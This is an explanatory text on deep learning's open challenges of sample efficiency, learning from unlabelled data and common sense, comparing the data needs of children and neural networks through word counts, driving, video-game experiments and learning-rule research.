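# Open challenges for deep learning: learning from unlabelled data, sample efficiency and common-sense understanding

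## What are the challenges, and why were they thought to belong together?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing rules. Most speech recognisers, image classifiers and chatbots use it. Three of its long-standing weaknesses come up together so often that researchers tend to treat them as one problem. Networks usually need far more examples than a person does to learn the same skill. Most of the world's text, pictures and video has no labels describing what it contains, and for years networks could make little use of it. And a system that does very well at one narrow task may lack everyday knowledge that a small child has, such as the fact that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

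### What a network is, and three ways to train one

A neural network is a stack of layers of units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one keeps positive sums and turns negative sums into zero). In a network that recognises objects, the numbers at the bottom are the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and the numbers at the top are scores for possible answers such as cup, bowl or shoe. The weights usually start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. Training means finding better values for the weights, and a large network can have billions of weights.

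Suppose a network is being trained to recognise cups. A training example is one item of data, here a photograph. A label is the correct answer that somebody has attached to it, here "cup". The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, so it is large when the photograph shows a cup and the network gives "cup" a low score. After each small batch of examples, the training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight in that direction. This is called gradient descent. In his lecture slides *Energy-Based Learning* (2021), Yann LeCun likened it to walking down a mountain in fog by always taking the steepest way down. Each example gives only a rough idea of which way that is, so the path wanders.

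Training a network on labelled photographs, a form of supervised learning, teaches it to tell a cup from a bowl but doesn't require it to learn what cups do.

Reinforcement learning does not use labels. The system acts and occasionally receives a reward, a single number that rates how well it did. For example, a robot arm might earn a point each time it moves a cup across the table without knocking it off. It has to find out by trial and error which of its many movements earned the point, and this may take many failed attempts.

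In self-supervised learning, the right answers come from the data itself. For example, researchers can hide the last second of a video in which a hand pushes a cup towards the edge of a table, and train a network to predict it from the rest. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording already contains what happened next, though this kind of prediction is harder with video than with text. Unsupervised learning is the older and broader term. In the Meta AI essay *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra call that term misleading because, they argue, a self-supervised network gets far more feedback than a supervised one.

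The point about feedback can be roughly quantified. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, note in their Turing Lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), that a label for one of N categories carries at most log₂ N bits of information on average. With a thousand categories, that is about ten bits per photograph, however much the photograph shows. A reward also carries only a few bits and may come rarely; LeCun (2019) had called it "weak feedback" on an earlier slide. A short video clip holds millions of pixel values, and the network can learn from its error on each value it has to predict. This comparison overstates video's advantage, since many of those values are unpredictable noise that teaches the network nothing about cups, but even a small useful fraction would come to more than ten bits.

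### Sample efficiency, common sense and intuitive physics

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one learner recognises nine cups in ten after five photographs and another needs five thousand, the first is a thousand times as sample-efficient at that level, though the ratio may differ at other levels. Bengio and his co-authors use the term sample complexity for the number of examples a learner needs before it does well on new cases, so lower sample complexity means higher sample efficiency.

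The number of examples needed matters most where they are hard to obtain. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that this is true of every example in reinforcement learning, because each must be sampled from the environment. It also describes the standard case in deep learning as training from random weights, with no prior knowledge. Adults always have prior knowledge when they learn something new, and much of the argument below depends on this difference.

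Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that people rarely state because everyone has it. For example, people know that coffee spills when a cup tips over, that the cup will not right itself, and that its owner will be annoyed. Common sense includes intuitive physics, the ability to judge without calculation how everyday objects will behave. LeCun, crediting the computer scientist Jitendra Malik, describes common sense as a collection of models of the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he adds that these models indicate what is likely, what is plausible and what is impossible. This makes a vague notion easier to test, because experimenters can check the models' predictions.

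### How LeCun, Bengio and Hinton stated the challenges

In February 2020 the three laureates spoke at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, began by distinguishing deep learning from supervised learning, and said that the limits people complained of were those of supervised learning. Supervised learning works very well where there is plenty of labelled data. Reinforcement learning works well in games and simulations but needs an enormous number of trials. His example, according to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020), was OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's Cube, which had needed the equivalent of 10,000 years of simulated practice. A car learning to drive this way on real roads would crash many times before it succeeded.

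LeCun then named three challenges. The first was to learn with fewer samples or trials. The other two, reported by Synced (2020), were to make reasoning compatible with gradient-based learning and to learn to plan complex sequences of actions by breaking a task into sub-tasks. TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020) quotes him as saying of planning, "We have no idea how to do this."

Most of the talk was about the first challenge, which covers all the subjects of the following chapters. The problem was sample efficiency, and the remedy was learning from unlabelled data, which LeCun described as "learning to represent the world before learning a task". He said babies and animals learn this way. He hoped that if a system absorbed enough background knowledge by observation, it might reach a point where "some sort of common sense may emerge". By the 2022 position paper, the remedy had become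 part of the first challenge, which was now how machines can learn to represent the world, predict and act "largely by observation".

The Turing Lecture gives a slightly different list. Supervised learning needs too much labelled data, and model-free reinforcement learning (which learns from rewards without any model of how the environment responds) needs far too many trials. Current systems cope badly when conditions differ from those in training, while people adapt after very few examples. Deep learning does best at quick, effortless tasks such as perception, and was only beginning on tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps. Bengio and colleagues treat the difficulty with changed conditions as a special case of sample complexity (the amount of data a learner needs), so they too place sample complexity near the centre of the problem. They also predicted that scaling up would improve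 existing systems a lot but would not by itself remove the fundamental deficiencies. The largest language model they mention is GPT-3, with 175 billion weights.

### The argument that joins them

LeCun's favourite illustration is learning to drive. In a short essay from about the time of the AAAI talk, LeCun, in *Learning From Observation*, put the figure for a person at around 20 hours of practice. Systems that imitate human drivers took hundreds of thousands of hours, he wrote, and reinforcement learning took millions. He concluded that the field was missing something big, and his account of what it was missing comes down to four claims:

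1. Infants learn how the world works mostly by watching it.
2. What they gain is a model of the world that predicts what will happen next, and common sense consists largely of this model.
3. People who have such a model need only a few trials to learn a new task.
4. A network that learns to predict the hidden parts of unlabelled data will acquire a similar model, and the same benefit with it.

If all four hold, the three challenges are one problem, and learning from unlabelled data is the way to approach it. None of the four was an established result when LeCun put the argument together, and his wording was tentative. His 2021 slides include the line "Perhaps common sense emerges from this knowledge?", and the essay with Misra uses the phrase "working hypothesis".

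The claim that infants learn by watching rests on the order in which they learn things. A chart by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, which LeCun often shows, puts object permanence (the knowledge that a hidden object still exists) in the first months of life and gravity some months later. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) says babies learn that unsupported objects fall at about nine months. Babies of a few months can do little except look, so they seem likely to learn by looking. The ages alone don't prove this, because a brain that matured according to an inborn plan would also reach its milestones in a regular order.

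Some of the strongest reservations come from LeCun and Dupoux themselves. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that no animal starts from a randomly connected network, and that even newborns choose their own data by turning towards faces and speech. The cup on the table is an awkward example too. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how infants learn about gravity, and LeCun's example is eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw one toy after another to the floor and watch it fall, which is a fairly systematic experiment. "Mostly by watching" may be true of a baby's first months but much less true of the months when babies learn about gravity.

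Infants show surprise at impossible events, which suggests that they expected something else. It is harder to say whether a network's good predictions imply anything comparable. A network that has processed ten thousand clips of falling cups might predict the next fall correctly but still be wrong about a cup glued to the table. Dupoux and his co-authors list this difficulty in telling correlation from causation among the weaknesses of learning from observation alone.

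The claim that a model speeds up learning is probably the most intuitive of the four. A new driver who has never driven on snow knows that snow is slippery and slows down. A system without that knowledge may need thousands of trials to learn not to take a bend too fast. *Learning to Play* finds that in games, methods that plan with a model need fewer samples than methods without one. But a programmer can write the rules of a board game into the model, whereas an infant has to acquire its model some other way. The benefit also seems to vary with the skill. Dupoux and colleagues note that children learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over until they can do it, rather than by copying adults. The figure of 20 hours of driving practice also leaves out the earlier years of seeing and moving, which makes it harder to count how much less data people need.

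The last claim, about networks, is the one engineers can act on, and its early record was mixed. By 2020 self-supervised models such as Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, held the records on the main language benchmarks. LeCun expected video to follow soon. In the 2026 conversation he says that he had not expected the method to succeed mainly in language, and that learning from video has turned out much harder. Text is an odd substitute for what an infant sees, because people who already have common sense wrote it. Babies don't get their everyday knowledge from text, so a network that does is weak evidence for the claims about infants. Such a network might also be no more sample-efficient than before, and a network that did learn from little data might still lack common sense about everyday objects.

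By December 2026, language models have proved major theorems that mathematicians had long left open, so reasoning, the second item on LeCun's list, has advanced much further since AAAI than he or most others expected. But developers train these models on trillions of words, more than anyone could read in many lifetimes. In March 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argued that the models still lack the ability to learn, because their weights stay fixed once they are in use and human engineers have to collect new data and train them again. The three researchers also worry that good text is running short. LeCun has a stake in the answer, since he now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company named after the kind of AI he wants to build. The models may have acquired something like common sense, but from far more data than a child needs. Or they may have reached high ability without needing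 a child's kind of common sense, in which case the three challenges were less closely tied than the argument of 2020 assumed.

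## How much more data do neural networks need than people, and is the comparison fair?

The gap is easiest to measure in language, because researchers can count words. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age eighteen, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. A token, the unit of text that a language model reads, is on average somewhat less than a word, so the true count would be a little higher. By his estimate, the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times what the eighteen-year-old has heard and read, and two hundred trillion is a million times as much.

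The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) had arrived at a smaller ratio three years earlier, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. Frank estimated that a child hears up to a million words a month in a talkative home and about 100,000 in a quiet one, or between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. A twenty-year-old who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. The models of the time had trained on roughly half a trillion to 3.6 trillion tokens, and Frank concluded that they received 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. Training sets have grown since then. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (October 2026) estimates that a child receives 10 million to 100 million words and that many current models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, so its ratios also start at 10,000 but run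 up to a million.

All of these ratios leave out how much each learner can do by the end. A leading language model can draft a contract in Portuguese and explain the synthesis of a steroid, which few eighteen-year-olds can do, and some of its trillions of training tokens went into learning that. A fairer comparison would pick one thing that children can do and measure how much text a network needs to do it equally well.

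*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) makes a rough comparison for grammar. It follows Pythia-160m, a small language model with 160 million weights, through its training. The test, BLiMP, pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, and the model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The model's score rose gradually from chance level to 74% after 300 billion tokens, or about 230 billion words. A child meets perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model had about 2,300 times as much, and its grammar was probably still worse than a thirteen-year-old's. The ratio would be different at another score, and 300 billion tokens is only where the training ended. The paper treats the comparison as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

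The comparison depends heavily on which skill is measured. One reader who commented on Patel's essay pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next word of a text, which is what the models spend most of their training on. People never reach the models' level at this, however much they read, so they can't be called more efficient at it. That is a fair point about next-word prediction, but most people care about other skills. Frank gives the example of a child who hears very little language at home and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. He wrote in 2023 that language models trained on as little language as a child hears could at best continue a sentence incoherently.

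### Driving and other physical skills

For driving, the ratio depends mostly on whether a person's experience before their first lesson counts as training. LeCun compares the 20 hours a person takes to learn to drive with the hundreds of thousands of hours used to train systems that imitate human drivers, a ratio of 10,000 or more. But a sixteen-year-old has already been awake for about 93,000 hours. If those hours count, the systems needed only a few times more training than the person.

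Patel counts the teenager's sixteen years and still gets a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, because he compares them with the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for cars that work on public roads. As a rough check, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, or 8 million hours at 25 miles an hour, which is nearly 90 times the teenager's waking life. Tesla owners have covered about 10 billion miles using the company's supervised self-driving software, which is more than 4,000 times the teenager's waking life at the same speed. Neither figure exactly measures training data, since Tesla probably doesn't train on every mile and Waymo adds a great deal of simulated driving. The network also has to fit into the car's computer, which may increase the amount of data it needs. A ratio between a hundred and several thousand seems defensible, which is much lower than the ratio for language.

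In Patel's other physical example, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended jobs. The person already has decades of practice using their own arms, though, so here too it's doubtful that only the hours spent on the new task should count.

### Whether the senses make up the difference

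One possible explanation Frank lists for the gap is that children learn words along with sights, sounds, textures and smells, while a language model gets mostly words. A child who hears "cup" can usually see a cup, and may be holding it. Counting only words therefore understates the data available to the child.

How much more data neural networks need than people depends on the unit. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sensory data is included. Ten billion would be about 26 tokens per waking second, and a hundred billion about 260. At a hundred billion, the ratio to a model trained on 20 trillion tokens falls from 100,000 to 200. If the data is measured in bits, the person has received more than the model. Physiologists have estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second,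 or nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over eighteen years of waking hours. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, or four per token, so even 40 trillion tokens hold only about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a twentieth of the eye's total. However, much of the visual data is repetitive, because people see the same scenes many times from slightly different angles.

Patel answers that none of this data can be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people go without much of it and are just as intelligent. All the bits in the sum above come from sight, so someone blind from birth gets none of them. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. The essayist Gwern makes the same argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, but says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, even though their fluid intelligence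 (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn fast because they receive a huge volume of sensory data, but weaker evidence that physical experience doesn't matter. A blind child still picks cups up, drops them and hears an adult complain, while a model trained only on text has no such experience. A modest amount of it might be enough for people to learn fast.

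Children also choose much of their own data, and choosing well can in principle greatly reduce how much a learner needs. In a guessing game with a million possible answers, a player who halves the possibilities with each question needs 20 questions, while one who tries answers at random needs half a million on average. Gwern accepts that such an advantage could in theory explain the whole gap, but doubts that it does, because what children choose to explore doesn't look very informative. Frank puts more emphasis on social interaction. Adults often simplify their speech for a child, and the child takes part in the conversation, whereas a language model in pretraining reads text that nobody wrote for it and cannot ask questions about it.

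### What evolution could have passed on

Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be unfair to compare it with a network that starts from random weights. The network may need its trillions of training tokens just to make up for not having that evolutionary history.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to carry anything like a trained network's weights. It has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds two bits per pair, or about 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte per pair.) Only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. The mismatch is even larger with the brain, which has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, whose strengths are its closest equivalent to weights. Even if the whole genome did nothing but set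 those strengths, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. A child therefore can't inherit the strengths individually and has to acquire most of them by growing and learning.

The genome can hold a plan for which brain regions connect to which, along with settings that govern learning and signals such as hunger, pain and curiosity that mark some experiences as good or bad. Patel thinks evolution contributed roughly this. Frank mentions a stronger proposal, that infants start life with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. The genome's small size doesn't rule this out either, because useful knowledge can be very compact. For example, it takes only a short sentence to state that things continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, and a learner that assumed this from the start could learn from much less evidence. The size of the genome is a good argument against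 inherited weights, but it doesn't settle how many examples a good starting assumption can replace, which researchers have tried to measure with video games.

### How much prior knowledge is worth

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how people played a video game when they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The player moves a figure along platforms and up ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They made several versions of the game, most differing only in appearance, and gave each to a separate group of 120 people.

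| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textures hide where the figure can walk or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
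| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Extra blocks everywhere hide which ones are objects | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues above hidden at once | 20 or more |

When the key looked like a plain block, only 42 of the 120 players reached it before the door, while nearly everyone did in the original game. With all the visual cues hidden, players died 40 times on average, up from about three, and their paths looked almost random.

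A more cluttered picture might slow down any learner. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity on redrawn versions of a smaller game. Hiding what objects meant, which things were objects, or where the figure could walk made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of any of these. It was slower only when similar things looked different, needing about twice as many actions. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture and so is built to treat things that look alike as alike.

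Prior knowledge explains some of the human advantage here, but much of it remains unexplained. In the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. Meaningless textures raised the human figure to 6,500, but the agent still needed about 600 times as many. The hardest version of the large game slowed people by a factor of eleven, and agents of the time could not finish the large game because it was too big. Even in the hardest version, players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals. Many of them also gave up on it, so the average probably leaves out the slowest. Prior knowledge therefore gave people at least about a tenfold advantage in this game. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, they went straight to a princess they took for the goal and missed some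 hidden rewards, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave human-like knowledge to a machine. Their program, EMPA, starts out with the ideas that a game contains objects of various kinds, that something happens when two kinds touch (one may push, destroy or pick up the other) and that certain conditions win or lose the game. It has to find out the rules of the particular game. To do so it scores each possible set of rules θ by Bayes' rule:

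p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ)

EMPA raises the probability of a set of rules if those rules made the observed events likely. It plans its moves with the most probable set, and deliberately brings together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They scored each player by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method that starts from random weights, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the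 median person. DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish the first two levels and failed to solve the rest within a million.

A small amount of the right knowledge can evidently reduce the data a learner needs by a large amount. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, but picking one takes only about 125 yes-or-no answers' worth of information, which a few hundred steps can supply. However, EMPA's knowledge fitted the task closely. It frames its guesses in the same description language that designers use to build such games, and it gets a list of objects and positions, whereas a person gets only a picture. EMPA also isn't a neural network, so its success doesn't show that a network could acquire the same knowledge from data.

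Prior knowledge also affects what a learner finds easy. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. Each category was defined by shape, pattern or size. For each one, the children saw six pairs of pictures for six seconds each, and the experimenter named one, three or all six pairs.

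When the pictures in a pair matched well in other respects, the children scored 100% on shape after one named pair, while the network scored 53%, about chance level. The network did better on size, scoring 91% to the children's 69%. When the pairs matched badly, the network scored 100% on size, while the children stayed between 48% and 62% however many names they heard. More names raised the network's score on shape to 80%, but only with well-matched pairs, and did not reliably help the children.

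The network had some advantages in this comparison. It went through its data 200 times, and even for unnamed pairs the researchers told it whether the two pictures belonged together, whereas the children just heard "Look at these!" Even so, these results make it hard to speak of one sample efficiency for people and another for networks. Children need very few examples when a category depends on something they already tend to notice, as everyday categories usually do because people made them up.

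### Experienced people against pretrained models

A fair comparison would match an experienced person with a network that has also had experience. Experience seems to make people much faster learners. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later a child can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of talk counted the same, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550, so a word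 with odds of 1 to 100 at 15 months would have odds of about 15 to 1 at 30 months.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, ran a comparable analysis on them and found values of κ around 1. It isn't clear why children accelerate. Their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and the words they already know help them work out new ones. Frank can't separate these causes with his data, and what parents hear a child say is only a rough guide to what the child knows. But if he is right, dividing lifetime totals is misleading for people, because it mixes the slow start of a one-year-old with the quick learning of a schoolchild.

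Patel argues that large models still learn slowly after training. He writes that hundreds of experts produce worked examples and marking schemes for each skill that developers want to add. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is probably the best argument in the essay, because the model has already been pretrained by then, so evolution and childhood don't explain the difference.

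The comparison applies mainly to learning that changes the weights. A large pretrained model can also learn in context, from the text it is currently reading, while its weights stay fixed. Given the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, it can often use the tool correctly straight away, which looks about as efficient as a person's learning. Several groups tested this kind of learning in 2026 with games whose rules the player has to discover.

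In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they act, on twelve games like those EMPA had played. The models received the colours and positions of the objects as text. Most of them needed about as many steps as human players to win a level for the first time, while two deep reinforcement-learning methods needed orders of magnitude more. But the models solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for the 32 people. After winning a level, some models also repeated their first route, including its detours, whereas people took a shorter one. The prompt contained general hints about grid games, and nobody can check what the models had read about such games in training. This matters less when comparing experienced learners, since the people had presumably played video games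 before too.

Other games showed a wider gap, at least for a while. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the score depends on how few actions a player needs. When the AI researcher François Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve all the games and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, the number of actions it needs is generally within the human range. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, though only with a special test set-up, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The human standard is the median player on each level, from panels of about ten members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance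 on ARC-AGI-3*.

When models fail at such games, it is mostly because they don't find the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) contains 70 games, each of which at least one person won on the first attempt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 unaided and 69 when given the rules. *AI GameStore* (2026), a February comparison on 100 games, also lists learning how a game's world works among the models' weakest points, along with memory and planning. Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so the weakness may have shrunk.

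Patel's argument therefore holds for training but is weaker for what a model can learn from a page or a game in front of it. However, a model whose weights stay fixed, the limitation Dupoux and colleagues criticized, doesn't retain what it learns this way. It has to reread its notes to play a game it learned a few days earlier, whereas a person would still remember how to play.

### Whether the brain has a better learning rule

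Some of the gap may come from the way brains adjust their connections. Neural networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses, but it probably isn't backpropagation, which would need precisely coordinated error signals running backwards through many layers of cells. One candidate is predictive coding, in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of the next. When the correct answer arrives, the middle layers settle into the activity that best fits both the input and the answer before the weights change.

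*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) compares the two rules by how directly each moves the output towards the correct answer. Its measure, target alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the error (the correct output minus the network's output) and the change in output after one update. It equals 1 when the output moves straight towards the answer. A lower value means the update also disturbs something the network already had right.

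Their smallest example has one input, one middle unit and two outputs, and every weight starts at 1. An input of 1 makes both outputs 1, but the correct outputs are −1 and 1, so only the first needs to change. A small step of backpropagation lowers the first output but also lowers the second by half as much, because both depend on the same middle unit. The combined change is about 27 degrees away from the right direction (a cosine of 0.89). With predictive coding, the second output moves only 0.4 times as far as the first, and the angle is about 22 degrees (a cosine of 0.93).

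The advantage is larger in deep and narrow networks. Oliviers and colleagues also prove that if each layer has a suitable learning rate of its own, predictive coding reaches a cosine of exactly 1 on a single example, and in most of their full training runs it needed fewer steps than backpropagation. But the proofs cover only linear networks, in which units just pass on their weighted sums. Many of the training runs used only 20 units per layer, and those on images also used small networks. The researchers call the layer-by-layer adjustment biologically implausible. The savings they found are also nowhere near a thousandfold. Brains work with slow, noisy cells and local signals, so a rule that suits them may not beat backpropagation on a computer chip. A better learning rule may well be part of the explanation, but so far the evidence for prior knowledge is much stronger.

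### What the gap implies

Patel concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether" and doubts that larger models would make up the difference. He thinks the labs have improved their models mainly by adding more and better data, and that they haven't clearly made training much more efficient.

Others argued the same year that, on the contrary, most of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair. In their view, the alarming ratios come from comparing experienced people with untrained networks, or sighted children with models that only read. Developers have also had little reason to use less data, because new text cost less than the extra computation needed to learn more from old text. On this view, known methods, such as letting a system practise inside a learned model of the world, would close the remaining gap but require more computation.

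The game experiments support much of the argument that people learn new tasks quickly because of earlier experience, but calling that experience "pretraining" can hide how much less data it contains. Pretrained models learn some new games about as fast as people because they have already processed trillions of tokens. The human equivalent, if it is childhood, contains 200 million words. Those who think the gap is mostly an artefact have to argue that the senses supply the missing data, but blind people learn without visual data, which weakens that argument. Similarly, if sixteen years of general experience are why people can learn to drive in 20 hours, a network trained on sixteen years' worth of varied video, games and text should be able to learn in 20 hours too. Nobody has managed this, although it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Such a network might be too big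 for a car's computer, but that would explain the lack of a commercial product better than the lack of a laboratory demonstration.

Poor sample efficiency matters less in practice than the ratios suggest, as Patel makes clear. He imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, but an AI developer can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can pay for itself. Poor sample efficiency does more harm in work with problems unlike any that developers could have collected examples of in advance. Patel thinks software engineering still includes a good deal of such work, and he expects demand for human engineers to be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

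## Why does a supervised network need so many examples?

A large network can represent an enormous number of rules, and many of them fit any set of training examples perfectly. Eliminating the wrong ones can take a great many more examples.

A learner that treats all possible rules for labelling objects as equally likely needs a labelled example of every kind of object, and each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of kinds. Suppose it has to tell cups from other things by whether an object is hollow, has a handle and is taller than it is wide. These three features give 2³ = 8 kinds of object. A rule labels each kind as a cup or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and the label for each new kind eliminates half of those that remain. After five kinds, eight rules still fit, and they split evenly on each of the three remaining kinds, so the learner has learned nothing about the kinds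 it hasn't seen. Ten features give 1,024 kinds, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion.

A learner that assumes a single feature determines the answer needs far fewer examples. With 20 features there are only 40 such rules, because each feature could count for or against, and each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. Ten examples are usually enough. But if the assumption is wrong, the learner won't find the right rule however many examples it sees. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the learner's assumptions as much as on the task.

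Photographs vary in fewer independent ways, or dimensions, than their number of pixels suggests, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 such dimensions for ImageNet, a standard collection of around ten million labelled photographs. A learner that copied the label of the most similar known photograph would still need examples close to every new one, and halving the typical distance between neighbours in 50 dimensions takes 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times as many photographs. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Networks nevertheless classify new photographs well, so they must be exploiting some further structure.

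Engineers build part of that structure in, for example with the shared pattern detectors of a convolutional network. In a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the three-by-three patch that a detector covers has only 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for the whole picture. The detector uses the same nine weights in all 900 positions, so each picture trains them 900 times over. A layer that connected every pixel to 900 separate outputs would have 921,600 weights and would have to learn to detect an edge separately at each position. This efficiency depends on assuming that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions suit photographs of cups, but the network still has to learn from the labels which patterns make something a cup.

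### Small labels, rare cases and shortcuts

A label for one of 1,000 classes carries at most about ten bits, so the labels on a million photographs carry at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Many phones use more than that to store one photograph. For a network with 25 million weights, the labels provide less than half a bit per weight.

Labels also provide less information as training goes on. At the start, when the network gives every class the same probability, a label carries ten bits. Once the network gives its top class a probability of 99% and is right 99% of the time, the average label adds less than 0.2 bits. Most of that information comes from the labels of the few photographs that the network gets wrong.

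Those tend to be unusual photographs, and a random collection contains few of them. If one cup in 10,000 has a lid but no handle, it takes about 100,000 random photographs of cups to include ten like it. Many words are also rare. By Zipf's law, the second most common word in a language occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed this law exactly, the 10,000th most common word would appear about once in every 120,000 words of text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) links this pattern, through a chain of theorems, to the slow and regular improvement of language models as their data grows. If that is right, part of the slowness comes from language itself and would affect any training method.

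Networks also learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training examples but fail elsewhere. Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cups and 500 of bowls, and 98% of the cups but only 2% of the bowls stand on saucers. A network can classify 980 of the 1,000 correctly just by detecting saucers. Only the other 20 push training towards what a cup looks like, and collecting 1,000 such exceptions would take 50,000 photographs. If every cup stood on a saucer and no bowl did, more photographs from the same source would never help. In 2018, radiology researchers found a similar problem in a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common in one system's images than in the others'. It often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training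 images.

### Networks against hand-built methods

Theory rarely gives a usable estimate of how many examples a real network needs, so engineers use rules of thumb, such as ten to fifty examples for every weight. In *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples*, Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein (2023) measured this number on tasks for which experts already had excellent methods that need no training. The "model" in the title is a mathematical description of how the data arises.

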